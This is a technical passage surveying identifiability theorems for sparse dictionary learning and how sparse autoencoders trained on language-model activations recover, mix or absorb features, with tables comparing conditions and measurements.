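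Some such property is necessary if the coefficients can take any values. Suppose that A_2 is active in every sample that contains A_1. For any number λ,

x_1A_1 + x_2A_2 = x_1(A_1 − λA_2) + (x_2 + λx_1)A_2,

so A_1 − λA_2 can replace A_1 without adding an active atom to any sample. This holds even if A_2 often appears without A_1.

The theorem also weakens the condition on A, requiring atoms to be linearly independent only within the union of any two supports that occur. Suppose A has six atoms in five dimensions, the coordinate directions e_1, …, e_5 and a multiple of e_1 + e_3 + e_5. The first, third, fifth and sixth atoms are dependent, so the spark condition fails for k = 2. But if the supports are the six neighbouring pairs in a circle, no two of them together contain those four atoms, and the data still determine the dictionary.

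With noise, any dictionary that fits the samples to within a small enough ε has atoms within C_1ε of the true ones, after reordering and rescaling. The constant C_1 is computable and depends on A and the coefficients. If the learner overestimates the number of atoms by q, where q is below m/(r − 1), the fitted dictionary still contains at least m − (r − 1)q of the true atoms. In the grid, r is 2, so a fitted dictionary of 10,100 atoms contains at least 9,900 of the true ones.

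The number of supports falls, but not the number of samples on each. Garfinkle and Hillar need more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) samples in general position on each support, which is over 10²⁴³ for the grid. They know of no efficient way, in general, to check that a proposed solution is unique. Checking the spark condition alone is NP-hard.

### Competing dictionaries of other sizes

Researchers who study language models don't know how many atoms to look for. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) therefore compares the true dictionary with alternatives that have a different number of atoms m′ and a different number k′ of active atoms. It assumes that all coefficients are non-negative and that both the true dictionary and the alternatives satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, which means that multiplying by the dictionary doesn't shrink any vector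 with at most twice as many non-zero entries as a sample has active atoms by more than a fixed factor.

Their condition on the data, K-richness, applies to every support of size k. The coefficient vectors that occur on that support must not fit into finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. Under this condition, an alternative that represents every input exactly is the true dictionary, up to order, if any of the following holds:

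- it has the same size and sparsity (m′ = m and k′ = k);
- it is sparser (k′ < k), whatever its size;
- it is smaller and less than twice as dense (m′ < m and k′ < 2k).

The second and third cases contradict the conclusion, so no such alternatives exist. An argument like that of Hillar and Sommer rules out a sparser dictionary. Such a dictionary has finitely many supports, so their spans cannot cover the rich set of inputs on S unless one of them contains the whole span of S, which takes at least k atoms.

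In the third case, which is harder, Peng and colleagues link each true atom to the alternative atoms that represent it. They show that if k′ < 2k, every set of true atoms is linked to at least as many alternative atoms as it contains. By Hall's theorem, each true atom can then be matched to a different alternative atom, so m′ ≥ m.

The bound of 2k cannot be raised in general. For example, if k = 1 and the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, dropping the third atom leaves a smaller dictionary that still represents every sample, but samples along the diagonal need two active atoms instead of one. If the alternative dictionary is larger than the true one and k′ = k, matching the spans of supports that share one atom shows that the alternative contains all the true atoms and possibly some extra ones. The theorem does not settle the case where the alternative is larger and k′ > k.

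K-richness is a strong assumption. For k ≥ 2, no finite data set satisfies it, because finitely many vectors lie on finitely many lines. The theorem is therefore about all possible inputs and gives no sample size. K-richness also requires every combination of k atoms to occur, and there are about 3 × 10³³ combinations when m = 10,000 and k = 10.

Hierarchies violate this condition because if every text about potatoes is also about food, the atom for potatoes never appears without the atom for food, and the identity with λ applies. As Peng and colleagues point out, the new coefficients are still non-negative for λ ≥ 0, and both features are still active on the same inputs, so the data determine when the potato feature is active but not its direction.

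### Agreement between two trained networks

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) must agree. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite activations as sparse combinations of learned directions. Their conditions concern the supports that each trained SAE actually uses:

- For every atom i, two supports must occur that have only i in common.
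- For every pair of atoms i and j, two disjoint supports must occur, one containing i and the other containing j.

These conditions are close to the singleton intersection property, and the rows and columns of the grid satisfy both. If the restricted isometry property also holds on the union of every two supports that occur, and both SAEs reconstruct every input closely enough, then the two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and coefficients, up to order and sign.

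The theorem also needs a condition on the coefficient values. The first version of this condition was too weak because it required only that each support have k sufficiently different samples. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues found the error while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from GPT-6 Astra.

The block of four is a counterexample to the original version. With k = 2, both dictionaries are orthonormal, the six pairs meet the support conditions, the reconstruction is exact, and the samples A_1 + A_2 and A_1 − A_2 are orthogonal, but the dictionaries still differ. The corrected condition requires the coefficients on each support to spread over a set of positive volume. The second SAE has only C(m, k) supports, so one of them must cover at least a fraction 1/C(m, k) of that volume, and the samples it covers include k that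 are linearly independent.

This step makes the constants extremely small. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, the sizes in Nelson and colleagues' experiments, the theorem requires a reconstruction error below 10⁻³⁸⁰⁰ times the size of the largest activation. The result is also only about agreement, and they do not claim that the shared dictionary is the true one.

The table compares the conditions. "Non-negligible" means at least an inverse polynomial fraction of the samples.

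| Result | Condition on supports | Condition on A | What the data determine | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, ±1 values | Every triple together in a non-negligible share | RIP, k up to n over a power of log m | Every atom, from polynomially many samples | None known at this k |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, general values | Every atom without any given small set of others, in a non-negligible share | Same | Same | For k up to about √n, if A is incoherent and some supports are random |
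| Hillar and Sommer | All supports of size k, with k + 1 samples or more on each | Any 2k atoms independent | Atoms and coefficients, from exact data | None known in general |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | Equally many for each atom, with only that atom in common | Independence within unions of two supports | Atoms, with error proportional to the noise | None known in general |
| Peng and colleagues | All supports of size k, each with a rich set of values | Lower half of RIP | Atoms, even against sparser or smaller alternatives | None given |
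| Nelson and colleagues | Pairs that share only atom i, and disjoint pairs that separate i from j | RIP on unions of two supports | Agreement between two SAEs | None guaranteed to reach the required error |

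## The geometry of feature directions found in language models

Smoothed analysis assumes less about the dictionary than any of these uniqueness conditions. An adversary may choose any starting atoms, and random noise of size ρ then moves each one. We can't observe this noise directly in a language model, but it would affect the angles between feature directions, so measuring those angles puts upper limits on ρ.

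### Traces of a perturbation

In high dimensions, two atoms with independent noise of length ρ end up at least about √2·ρ apart, even if the adversary starts them out identical. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so ρ can be at most about √(1 − c). A single pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 would limit ρ to about 0.1.

For unit-length atoms, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ average m/n. If m is much larger than n, the noise alone also contributes about ρ²m/n in every direction of the space, so the smallest eigenvalue should be at least about ρ² times the average. Almost all of the noise lies outside any given plane. If the atoms for the twelve months formed a circle before the noise was added, for example, the noise would move each one about ρ away from the plane of the circle.

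The tensor methods depend on the smallest singular value of A ⊙ A, which is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix obtained by squaring every entry of AᵀA. For 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.88. A single pair of atoms with cosine c or −c lowers it to at most √(1 − c²), which is 0.14 for c = 0.99.

A well-conditioned A does not guarantee a well-conditioned A ⊙ A. If a dictionary contains the same orthonormal basis twice, every eigenvalue of AAᵀ is 2, but A ⊙ A has identical columns. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show what the singular values σ_i of A do determine, which is the mean squared cosine over all pairs of atoms:

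(σ_1⁴ + … + σ_n⁴ − m) / (m(m − 1)).

Dividing the mean squared cosine by τ² gives an upper limit on the share of pairs whose cosine exceeds τ in magnitude. The limit is loose. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the mean is at least 0.00106, and even at that minimum the limit allows an average atom up to 17 partners with cosines of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

None of the studies of learned dictionaries described below appears to report the singular values of A ⊙ A, although a laptop could compute them for 4,096 atoms in seconds.

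### Learned atoms are estimates

A network's own atoms are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them with recovery methods such as SAEs, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes. Measurements of "feature geometry" therefore usually describe an SAE's decoder, the matrix whose columns are its learned atoms. The angles between these atoms depend partly on how the SAE learns.

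The directions an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. After 10% of training, one SAE captured 82% of the variance of the activations, against 86% at the end, and most of its atoms still had a cosine of about 0.8 with their starting directions. Another SAE, whose atoms were forced to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions throughout training, captured 78.5% of the variance, against 85.2% without the restriction.

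Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles, and each atom of the restricted SAE can turn by at most 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8), so no two atoms can be closer than about 8 degrees. Such a dictionary would pass a test for near-parallel atoms whatever the language model's own features look like, because the randomness comes from the SAE.

The training objective can also make the learned atoms closer together than the true ones. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse two features with orthogonal atoms, one general and one specific, where the specific feature occurs only with the general one. When both occur with coefficient 1, the coefficients sum to 2, but a single atom halfway between the two reproduces the same activation with coefficient √2. Training that penalises the sum of the coefficients therefore favours a dictionary with the general atom and the halfway atom, which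 are 45 degrees apart.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions of this kind that every optimal dictionary with non-negative coefficients must satisfy. The conditions restrict the cosine between two atoms according to the values one coefficient takes while the other is zero. In an SAE trained on GPT-2-small, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs among 3,700 active atoms and found no violations. Applying the same SAE to other layers, or to French text, German text or code, did produce violations, so the conditions do not hold automatically.

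Dorrell also shows that a sufficiently wide dictionary has an optimal solution with one atom for each ray of data points. Atoms may therefore crowd together simply because the dictionary is large.

The overlap between learned directions also depends on the learning method. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the Babel function, which adds up an atom's overlaps with a group of others, as a better measure than the largest single cosine, which can make a mostly incoherent dictionary look bad because of one close pair. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on language-model activations, standard SAEs learn dictionaries with less overall overlap by this measure than an SAE that picks its atoms one at a time. Among atoms active on the same input, however, the standard SAEs often have more overlap.

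### Restricted isometry on the supports that occur

Nelson and colleagues measured the conditioning of small groups of atoms in SAEs with 4,096 atoms, of which k = 40 are active on each input. The ordinary RIP for the union of two supports would cover about 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 80 atoms. Their approximate RIP requires the inequality only for groups that are the union of the supports of two independently drawn inputs.

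Instead of the constant δ itself, Nelson and colleagues compute the mean of (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ of A_SᵀA_S, where A_S contains the atoms in S. For unit-length atoms, this equals the sum of the squared cosines over all ordered pairs in S, divided by the size of S. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, it should be about 79/768 = 0.103. To limit computation, they take S to be the 80 atoms with the largest encoder outputs on one input, which tends to select atoms that overlap strongly.

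The table gives their results for four kinds of 768-dimensional data: synthetic data from random atoms and from clustered atoms, layer 12 of the small language model Pythia-160M, and the vision model DINOv2. The standard SAE keeps the 40 largest positive coefficients, while the signed version keeps the 40 largest in magnitude. The penalised version adds a training penalty on the measured quantity, and the last version also computes its coefficients in five steps instead of one.

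| Data | Standard | Signed | Signed, penalised | Signed, penalised, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random atoms | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| Clustered atoms | 0.120 | 0.229 | 0.095 | 0.230 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
| DINOv2 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.130 | 0.137 |

For the standard SAE on Pythia-160M, 0.183 corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.048 between atoms in the same group, compared with 0.036 for random atoms, so the learned atoms overlap only slightly more on average.

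On the clustered data, the five-step SAE had a squared reconstruction error of 0.040, against 0.357 for the standard SAE, and its training runs agreed much better with one another. The true value is therefore probably close to 0.23, about twice what the standard SAE gives. The penalised SAE gave a value below that of random atoms, although the true atoms were clustered. The true atoms of Pythia-160M are unknown, so we can't tell which column comes closest to the true value.

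The average is also a poor guide to δ, which depends on the worst eigenvalue. With 80 eigenvalues and a mean squared deviation of 0.183, the squared deviations add up to 14.6. An eigenvalue of zero, which means exact linear dependence, contributes only 1 to that total. The average could rule out dependence only if it were below 1/80 = 0.0125, and even for random atoms it is far above that. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, δ is about 0.75.

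The near-identifiability theorem of Nelson and colleagues uses δ as follows. Suppose two SAEs satisfy the approximate RIP and the support and coefficient conditions described earlier, and both reconstruct every input to within ε. After matching and sign changes, each pair of atoms then differs by at most

2(1 + 2/α)η, with η = 2√k·ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

Here ζ measures how far k coefficient vectors with the same supports in both SAEs are from linear dependence. A similar bound holds for the coefficients. For k = 40 and δ = 0.75, the atoms differ by at most about 250ε/ζ, and the proof requires ε to be below about 0.001ζ. The standard SAE on Pythia-160M has a typical error of about 0.4 for inputs of length one, so the theorem would not apply even if ζ were as large as 1.

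### A known dictionary can leave the supports open

Two SAEs can agree on every atom and still disagree about which atoms are active. Nelson and colleagues prove this with an explicit dictionary:

1. The first k atoms are the coordinate directions e_1, …, e_k.
2. Two more atoms point along e_{k−1} + κe_k and κe_{k−1} + e_k, for some κ between 0 and 1.
3. All the remaining atoms lie anywhere in the span of e_1, …, e_k.

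Every vector in this span has two codes with k active atoms, one that uses e_{k−1} and e_k and one that uses the two extra atoms instead. With κ = 1/2, for example, e_{k−1} + e_k is about 0.745 times the sum of the two extra unit-length atoms. So for any continuous encoder whose reconstructions use the plane of e_{k−1} and e_k, there is another with the same reconstruction error that chooses different supports on some inputs.

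The theorem only shows that such dictionaries exist, and this one is extreme, since with k = 40 it would put 4,096 atoms in 40 dimensions. The ambiguity, however, needs only four atoms in a plane, the arrangement that made A ⊙ A singular in three dimensions. A perturbation would move the four atoms out of the plane and restore stability in theory, but swapping one pair for the other would then cause a reconstruction error of only order ρ. At ρ = 0.1 that is well below the error of 0.4 that SAEs already make, so an SAE might still learn either pair.

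### Opposite pairs and clusters

Some SAEs contain pairs of atoms that point in almost opposite directions, usually because standard SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, so a feature that takes both signs needs two atoms. Dorrell shows that for data along a single line, the optimal dictionary has one atom if more than half of the data points are at the minimum value, and two opposite atoms otherwise. This fits an earlier finding about Gemma 2, where atoms active on 10% to 50% of inputs formed opposite pairs, and the pairs disappeared when the SAE could use negative coefficients.

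Opposite atoms have the same tensor square, so each exact pair makes A ⊙ A singular. Merging the pair into one atom with a signed coefficient fixes this, and the theory already allows signed coefficients. Opposite pairs seem to contribute little to the values in the table. One exact pair among 80 atoms would add 0.025, but allowing negative coefficients left the value for Pythia-160M at 0.183.

Related features also form clusters. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) examines SAE features for informal language that are active in several languages. Their average cosine with one another is 0.065 at layer 9 and 0.152 at layer 20, while their average absolute cosine with 1,000 randomly chosen features is 0.015 and 0.0195 at the same layers. The random features have an average cosine of about 0.001 with one another, but this is weak evidence of incoherence, because large positive and negative cosines would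 cancel in the average.

Clusters this loose would hardly affect the tensor methods. If every pair in a group had a cosine of 0.152, the least singular value of A ⊙ A for the group would still be 0.99. The danger comes from the closest pairs, whose cosines can be much higher than the average.

For comparison, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes a dictionary of 32,000 atoms for the vision model DINOv2. The cosines between its atoms have heavier tails than those between random vectors. Some atoms form tight clusters, and a few pairs are nearly opposite, with meanings such as left and right or white and black. The singular values of the dictionary fall off sharply, so the atoms are concentrated in some directions and nearly absent from others. This may be because the activations vary more in some directions, and training puts more atoms where they reduce the error most. If ρ were large,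 the noise would keep the smallest singular values from falling so far.

### Circles and polygons

In some experiments, the true features are known without an SAE to estimate them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each of 1.6 million Wikipedia passages. They then trained a network to compress each passage's list of words into a few hundred numbers and reconstruct the list. Each word is a feature, and the network's weights give its direction.

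With 200 dimensions, the words cluster by meaning. The clusters weaken at 800 dimensions but return with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. With 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months form a circle when plotted along their two main directions of variation.

Correlations between the words explain this geometry. When "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, overlapping directions help the network reconstruct one from the other. Projecting the data onto its main directions of variation also needs smaller weights than giving each word its own direction of length one. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the squared weights add up to 1,000 instead of 10,000.

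*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces such shapes, for concepts of time, space and number, to regularities in the text. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the main patterns in the table of correlations are a sine and a cosine wave with a period of one year. Plotting one against the other gives a circle.

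Small toy networks can arrange their features in exact geometric shapes. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives conditions under which the features split into groups, each spread evenly over its own subspace as a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle), a polygon or a square antiprism. For a simplex of d + 1 atoms in d dimensions, the least singular value of A ⊙ A is √(1 − 1/d²), which is harmless for d ≥ 2. The tensor squares of a pentagon's five atoms lie in a three-dimensional space, and those of a square antiprism's eight atoms lie in a six-dimensional space, so A ⊙ A is singular for both shapes.

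If the atoms for the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle around the origin, A ⊙ A is singular. Moving each atom by independent noise with ρ = 0.1 in a space of many dimensions would raise the least singular value to about √2ρ = 0.14. Whether real atoms have a similar least singular value depends on how far they lie from the plane of their circle, which a plot of the two main directions cannot show.

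### Does training act as a perturbation?

The argument for a smoothed model of feature directions is that training is random. A language model's weights begin as independent random numbers, and each update uses a random batch of text. If some of that randomness survives, each atom is the sum of a structured part and a random remainder. Clusters and circles are compatible with this model because the adversary may choose the structured part. The remainder does not have to be Gaussian, since the bounds by Anari and colleagues require only enough uncertainty in each coordinate given the others.

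The main objection is that noise comes last in the smoothed model, whereas in training much of the randomness comes first and optimisation then works on it. Toy networks also start from random weights, yet their feature directions can end up forming exact polygons. Weight decay removes random components of the weights that the data do not sustain. If it shrinks weights by one part in 100,000 per step, less than 1% of such a component is left after 500,000 steps. Noise from the random batches replaces some of what is lost, but each batch moves many atoms at once, and the proofs need independent noise for each atom.

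The two readings lead to different predictions. If training acts as a perturbation, every atom should have a remainder of similar size that spreads over all n directions, is unrelated to meaning, and changes when someone retrains the language model. If structure determines the geometry, the angles between atoms should depend on the statistics of the text, recur across models trained from different random starts, and approach those of exact shapes as training continues.

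One could train the same language model from several random initializations, remove the geometry that all the copies share, and examine the rest. Using SAEs would complicate the comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that even SAEs trained on the same network share only some of their atoms.

The evidence so far suggests that the overall layout of feature directions is structured, most clearly in the experiment with known words. But the smoothed theorems depend only on the size of the part that this structure doesn't explain, which the evidence doesn't measure.

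### The scale in 4,096 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 atoms on activations from Llama-3-8B, which have n = 4,096 dimensions. The stated limit of the smoothed order-4 method is n²/10 atoms, or about 1.7 million here. Its proof supports only n²/64, or 262,144 atoms, but that is still twice as many as these SAEs have, so their size does not rule out the method.

The tensor is much harder to handle because its 4,096⁴ = 2⁴⁸ entries take up a pebibyte at four bytes each. The order of the indices does not matter, so only about one entry in 24 is distinct, but the distinct entries still take up more than 40 tebibytes. An algorithm might avoid storing the tensor by working directly from the samples, but FOOBI's linear system for 131,072 atoms would still have 8.6 billion unknowns.

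The stability guarantee is also very weak at this size. With ρ = 0.1, the lower bound (ρ/n)² on the least singular value of A ⊙ A is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring constants. If the singular value were that small, detecting the signal would take around 10³⁷ samples, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

The bound is probably very pessimistic. For 131,072 fully random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the least singular value is about 0.87, roughly a billion times larger than the bound. The value for a trained SAE could be computed from a 64-gibibyte table of squared cosines between its atoms, without forming the tensor.

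## How language-model features co-occur, and what sparse autoencoders recover

The estimates for Llama-3-8B assume independent coefficients, but features of real text are unlikely to be independent. We therefore need to know how far their supports are from random. Researchers can't observe these supports directly, so they infer them from a trained SAE, which makes its own errors.

### How an SAE assigns supports

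An SAE's encoder subtracts a learned offset from an activation y, takes the inner product of the result with one learned direction per atom, adds a learned bias to each, and sets most of the m resulting numbers to zero to give the coefficients. The decoder multiplies each atom by its coefficient, sums the products and adds back the offset. Gradient descent adjusts all the learned numbers to make the squared reconstruction error small.

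Sparse autoencoder designs differ in how they set coefficients to zero. The ReLU design zeroes negative encoder outputs, and its training objective penalises the sum of the coefficients. TopK keeps the k largest outputs, BatchTopK keeps k per sample on average over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each atom. The support of a sample is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients.

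The encoder makes a single pass, with no linear program or other search. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the resulting error with three atoms in the plane, 120 degrees apart, the arrangement used since the start. Let y = 0.7A_1 + 0.5A_2 + 0.3A_3, and let the encoder directions equal the atoms. The inner products are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the SAE recovers only A_1, with coefficient 0.3, and its error is half as long as y. A linear program restricted to non-negative coefficients would return 0.4 for A_1 and 0.2 for A_2, which reproduces y exactly.

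Cui and colleagues prove that such an SAE recovers independent, non-negative features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where at most one atom is active at a time. Their proof also requires every pair of atoms to have an inner product of zero or less. At most 2n vectors in n dimensions can meet this condition, but the SAEs for Llama-3-8B have 32n atoms.

### Frequency and hierarchy

Most theorems for random supports assume that all atoms are about equally common. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M and found that the atoms' activation frequencies span more than six orders of magnitude. About 62% of the atoms are active between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens. Another 127 are active fewer than 2.4 times per million, and 33 are active more than 26,700 times per million, including some active on up to 59% of tokens.

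In the semi-random model, common atoms cause no problems, but rare ones limit the random fraction β. If k were 40, an atom that appears once in a million tokens would require β to be below about 0.0004, which is still within the range the theorem covers.

Hierarchy is harder to accommodate. Peng and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 atoms on Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. They then used correlations to look for parent–child pairs, in which the child feature is active only when the parent is. They found 114,762 pairs, nearly one per atom, which form chains such as "Music", "Jazz", "John Coltrane". Since they found the pairs through correlations, the child in some pairs may sometimes be active without the parent.

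How much a hierarchy harms the tensor methods depends on how often the parent and child are active. For ±1 coefficients, the quantity that Barak and colleagues bound by τ is q/√(p_1p_2), where p_1 and p_2 are the two atoms' frequencies and q is the probability that both are active. For a parent and child, q is the child's frequency, so the quantity is the square root of the ratio of the child's frequency to the parent's. It is 0.1 if the child is present in 1% of its parent's samples and 0.5 if it is present in a quarter of them. Children that are rare relative to their parents therefore do little harm, provided that the coefficients have random signs. The count of 114,762 pairs does not give τ for ordinary pairs of features, which may co-occur often without either implying the other.

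### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested how SAEs represent hierarchical features. They used four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, each with coefficient 1 when active. One feature was active in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. With independent features, an SAE with four atoms recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one. The child's atom became a blend of both features, and the parent's atom stayed off whenever the child was active. They call this feature absorption.

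When a parent A_1 and its child A_2 are active with equal coefficients, the single atom A_1 + A_2 reproduces the sample with one active atom instead of two. A wrong dictionary that contains this atom therefore represents the sample more sparsely than the right one.

Absorption can still occur when a few samples separate the two features. Suppose that q samples contain both features and r samples contain only the child, that every active feature has coefficient 1, and that the SAE may use negative coefficients. The true dictionary needs 2q + r active atoms for these samples. The absorbed dictionary, which replaces A_2 with A_1 + A_2, needs q + 2r, because it represents the child alone as (A_1 + A_2) − A_1. It is therefore sparser whenever q > r. The semi-random algorithm rejects a direction that fails on a few samples, but SAE training minimises an average, on which those samples have little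 effect.

The same happens in language models. One public SAE for Gemma-2-2B has an atom that is active on most tokens that begin with S, but on "short" a different atom, specific to that word, is active instead. The "short" atom's cosine with the "starts with S" direction, found by training a linear classifier, is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's. But it is about five times as strongly active, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. Setting the "short" atom to zero sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared if the atom's "starts with S" component was removed beforehand. The model therefore uses the parent feature, "starts with S", on "short", and the SAE includes that feature in the child's atom.

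Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active atoms. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it includes only cases where a single absorbing atom dominates and the main atom is completely off.

Dorrell derives that, under objectives that penalise the sum of the coefficients, no optimal feature is active only when another is. An SAE that is optimal for such an objective therefore cannot contain an exact hierarchy, whatever the network represents. Peng and colleagues counted their pairs in TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

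### Too few atoms, or too few active ones

SAEs can also mix features that are merely correlated. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) analyses an SAE with fewer atoms than features. In the simplest case, one atom must represent two orthogonal features, a parent A_1 and its child A_2. A_1 appears alone in 30% of the samples and with A_2 in another 10%. The single direction with the smallest squared error then lies 17 degrees from A_1 towards A_2. If A_1 instead appears alone in 10% of the samples and with A_2 in 30%, the angle is 40 degrees.

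A sparsity penalty does not remove this mixture, because including some of A_2 in the atom never makes it activate on additional samples. The atom acquires a negative component of the missing feature if the two features co-occur less often than chance, and no component of it if they are independent.

To measure the effect in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 atoms. They then added 64 atoms to each SAE and continued training both the extended SAE and an unextended copy. If the old atoms contained parts of features that the new atoms now represent, the old atoms should shift along the new atoms' directions. They shifted more along these directions than along random ones. The difference was largest in SAEs with 4,096 atoms or fewer, and it was still present at 65,536.

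Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, find that atoms mix features in a similar way when the SAE has enough atoms but allows too few to be active. Their main test uses 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, so overcompleteness cannot cause the mixing. The features have correlated supports, with an average of 11 active per sample. SAEs set to 11 active atoms recovered every feature. With 5 active atoms, every atom mixed features, and with 18, many atoms were correct but others were not.

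With 5 active atoms, the trained dictionary has a squared error of 2.73 and the true one 4.88, so the training objective favours the wrong dictionary. Below the true number of active atoms, the correct dictionary is provably not even a local minimum. Gradually lowering the number of active atoms from 20 to 11 during training still gave the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many wrong.

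The true number of active atoms is unknown for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine between SAE atoms as a guide, since mixing true atoms makes the learned ones overlap. In SAEs with 32,768 atoms, this average rises sharply once fewer than about 200 atoms are active, and classifiers built on a few SAE atoms also work best near 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active atoms. But the guide is reliable only if the true atoms overlap little, which was not the case in the clustered data of Nelson and colleagues.

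| | Absorption | Too few atoms | Too few active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports that cause it | A child that implies its parent | Any correlation | Any correlation |
| Responsible part of training | Sparsity | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error |
| Worse when | The SAE is wider or sparser | The SAE is narrower | Sparsity exceeds that of the data |
| Typical result | The parent's atom misses some samples | Atoms contain parts of missing features | Atoms contain parts of correlated features |

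Changing the width therefore exchanges one error for another.

### Agreement between training runs

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different atoms, so the data and the objective alone do not determine the atoms. Paulo and Belrose paired the atoms of two SAEs one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their atoms, and two with 131,072 atoms on Llama-3-8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's atoms appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so a single run misses interpretable features.

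Agreement was lower with more atoms or more active atoms, and higher with longer training. Shared initialisation can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that the public Gemma Scope SAEs all use the same random seed, which probably explains some earlier reports of matching features across layers.

Song and colleagues report better agreement, with an average cosine of 0.80 between matched decoder directions on Pythia-160M. The two findings are compatible because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches. They also chose the training settings that gave the best agreement for each design. Average agreement rose with atom frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest atoms to 0.96 for the most common. TopK was among the most consistent designs for Song and colleagues, whereas Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with penalised ReLU SAEs.

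More training data also helps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of atoms that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its atoms match those it would learn from much more data.

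They also prove that two such SAEs converge to the same atoms if training reaches the optimum and the optimum is unique. Uniqueness is the identifiability question, and an earlier study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which they summarise, suggests that the optimum is often not unique. The atoms that change between runs lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur, as one would expect of atoms that always occur together.

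Separate SAE training runs can learn different atoms even when each run recovers the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on synthetic data with 80 known features. The SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77, because each run selected different spare atoms. Runs can also agree on an atom that is wrong, since absorption follows from the objective and two runs can therefore learn the same absorbed atom.

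### Features that persist as the dictionary grows

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on embeddings of 90 million texts from gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the 4,096-atom SAEs, 73% of atoms for the first model and 69% for the second had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger SAEs. Common features persisted more often than rare ones.

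They also trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on different collections of text. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. By comparison, pairs of the same collections shared a median of 1% of their principal components (directions of greatest variance), and at most 15%.

Their explanation is a theorem about dictionaries with fewer atoms than there are features. Let T(m) be the summed frequency of all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m atoms and the right sparsity, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible, recovers every feature whose frequency is at least a constant multiple of T(m). The theorem requires that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. A second version covers a simple hierarchy, but it guarantees only that the dictionary recovers when each feature is active, not the feature's direction.

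Far more features persisted in the experiment than the theorem guarantees. If the i-th most common feature had frequency proportional to 1/i², the theorem would cover on the order of √m features, or about 64 of 4,096, whereas about 2,900 were matched in the experiment.

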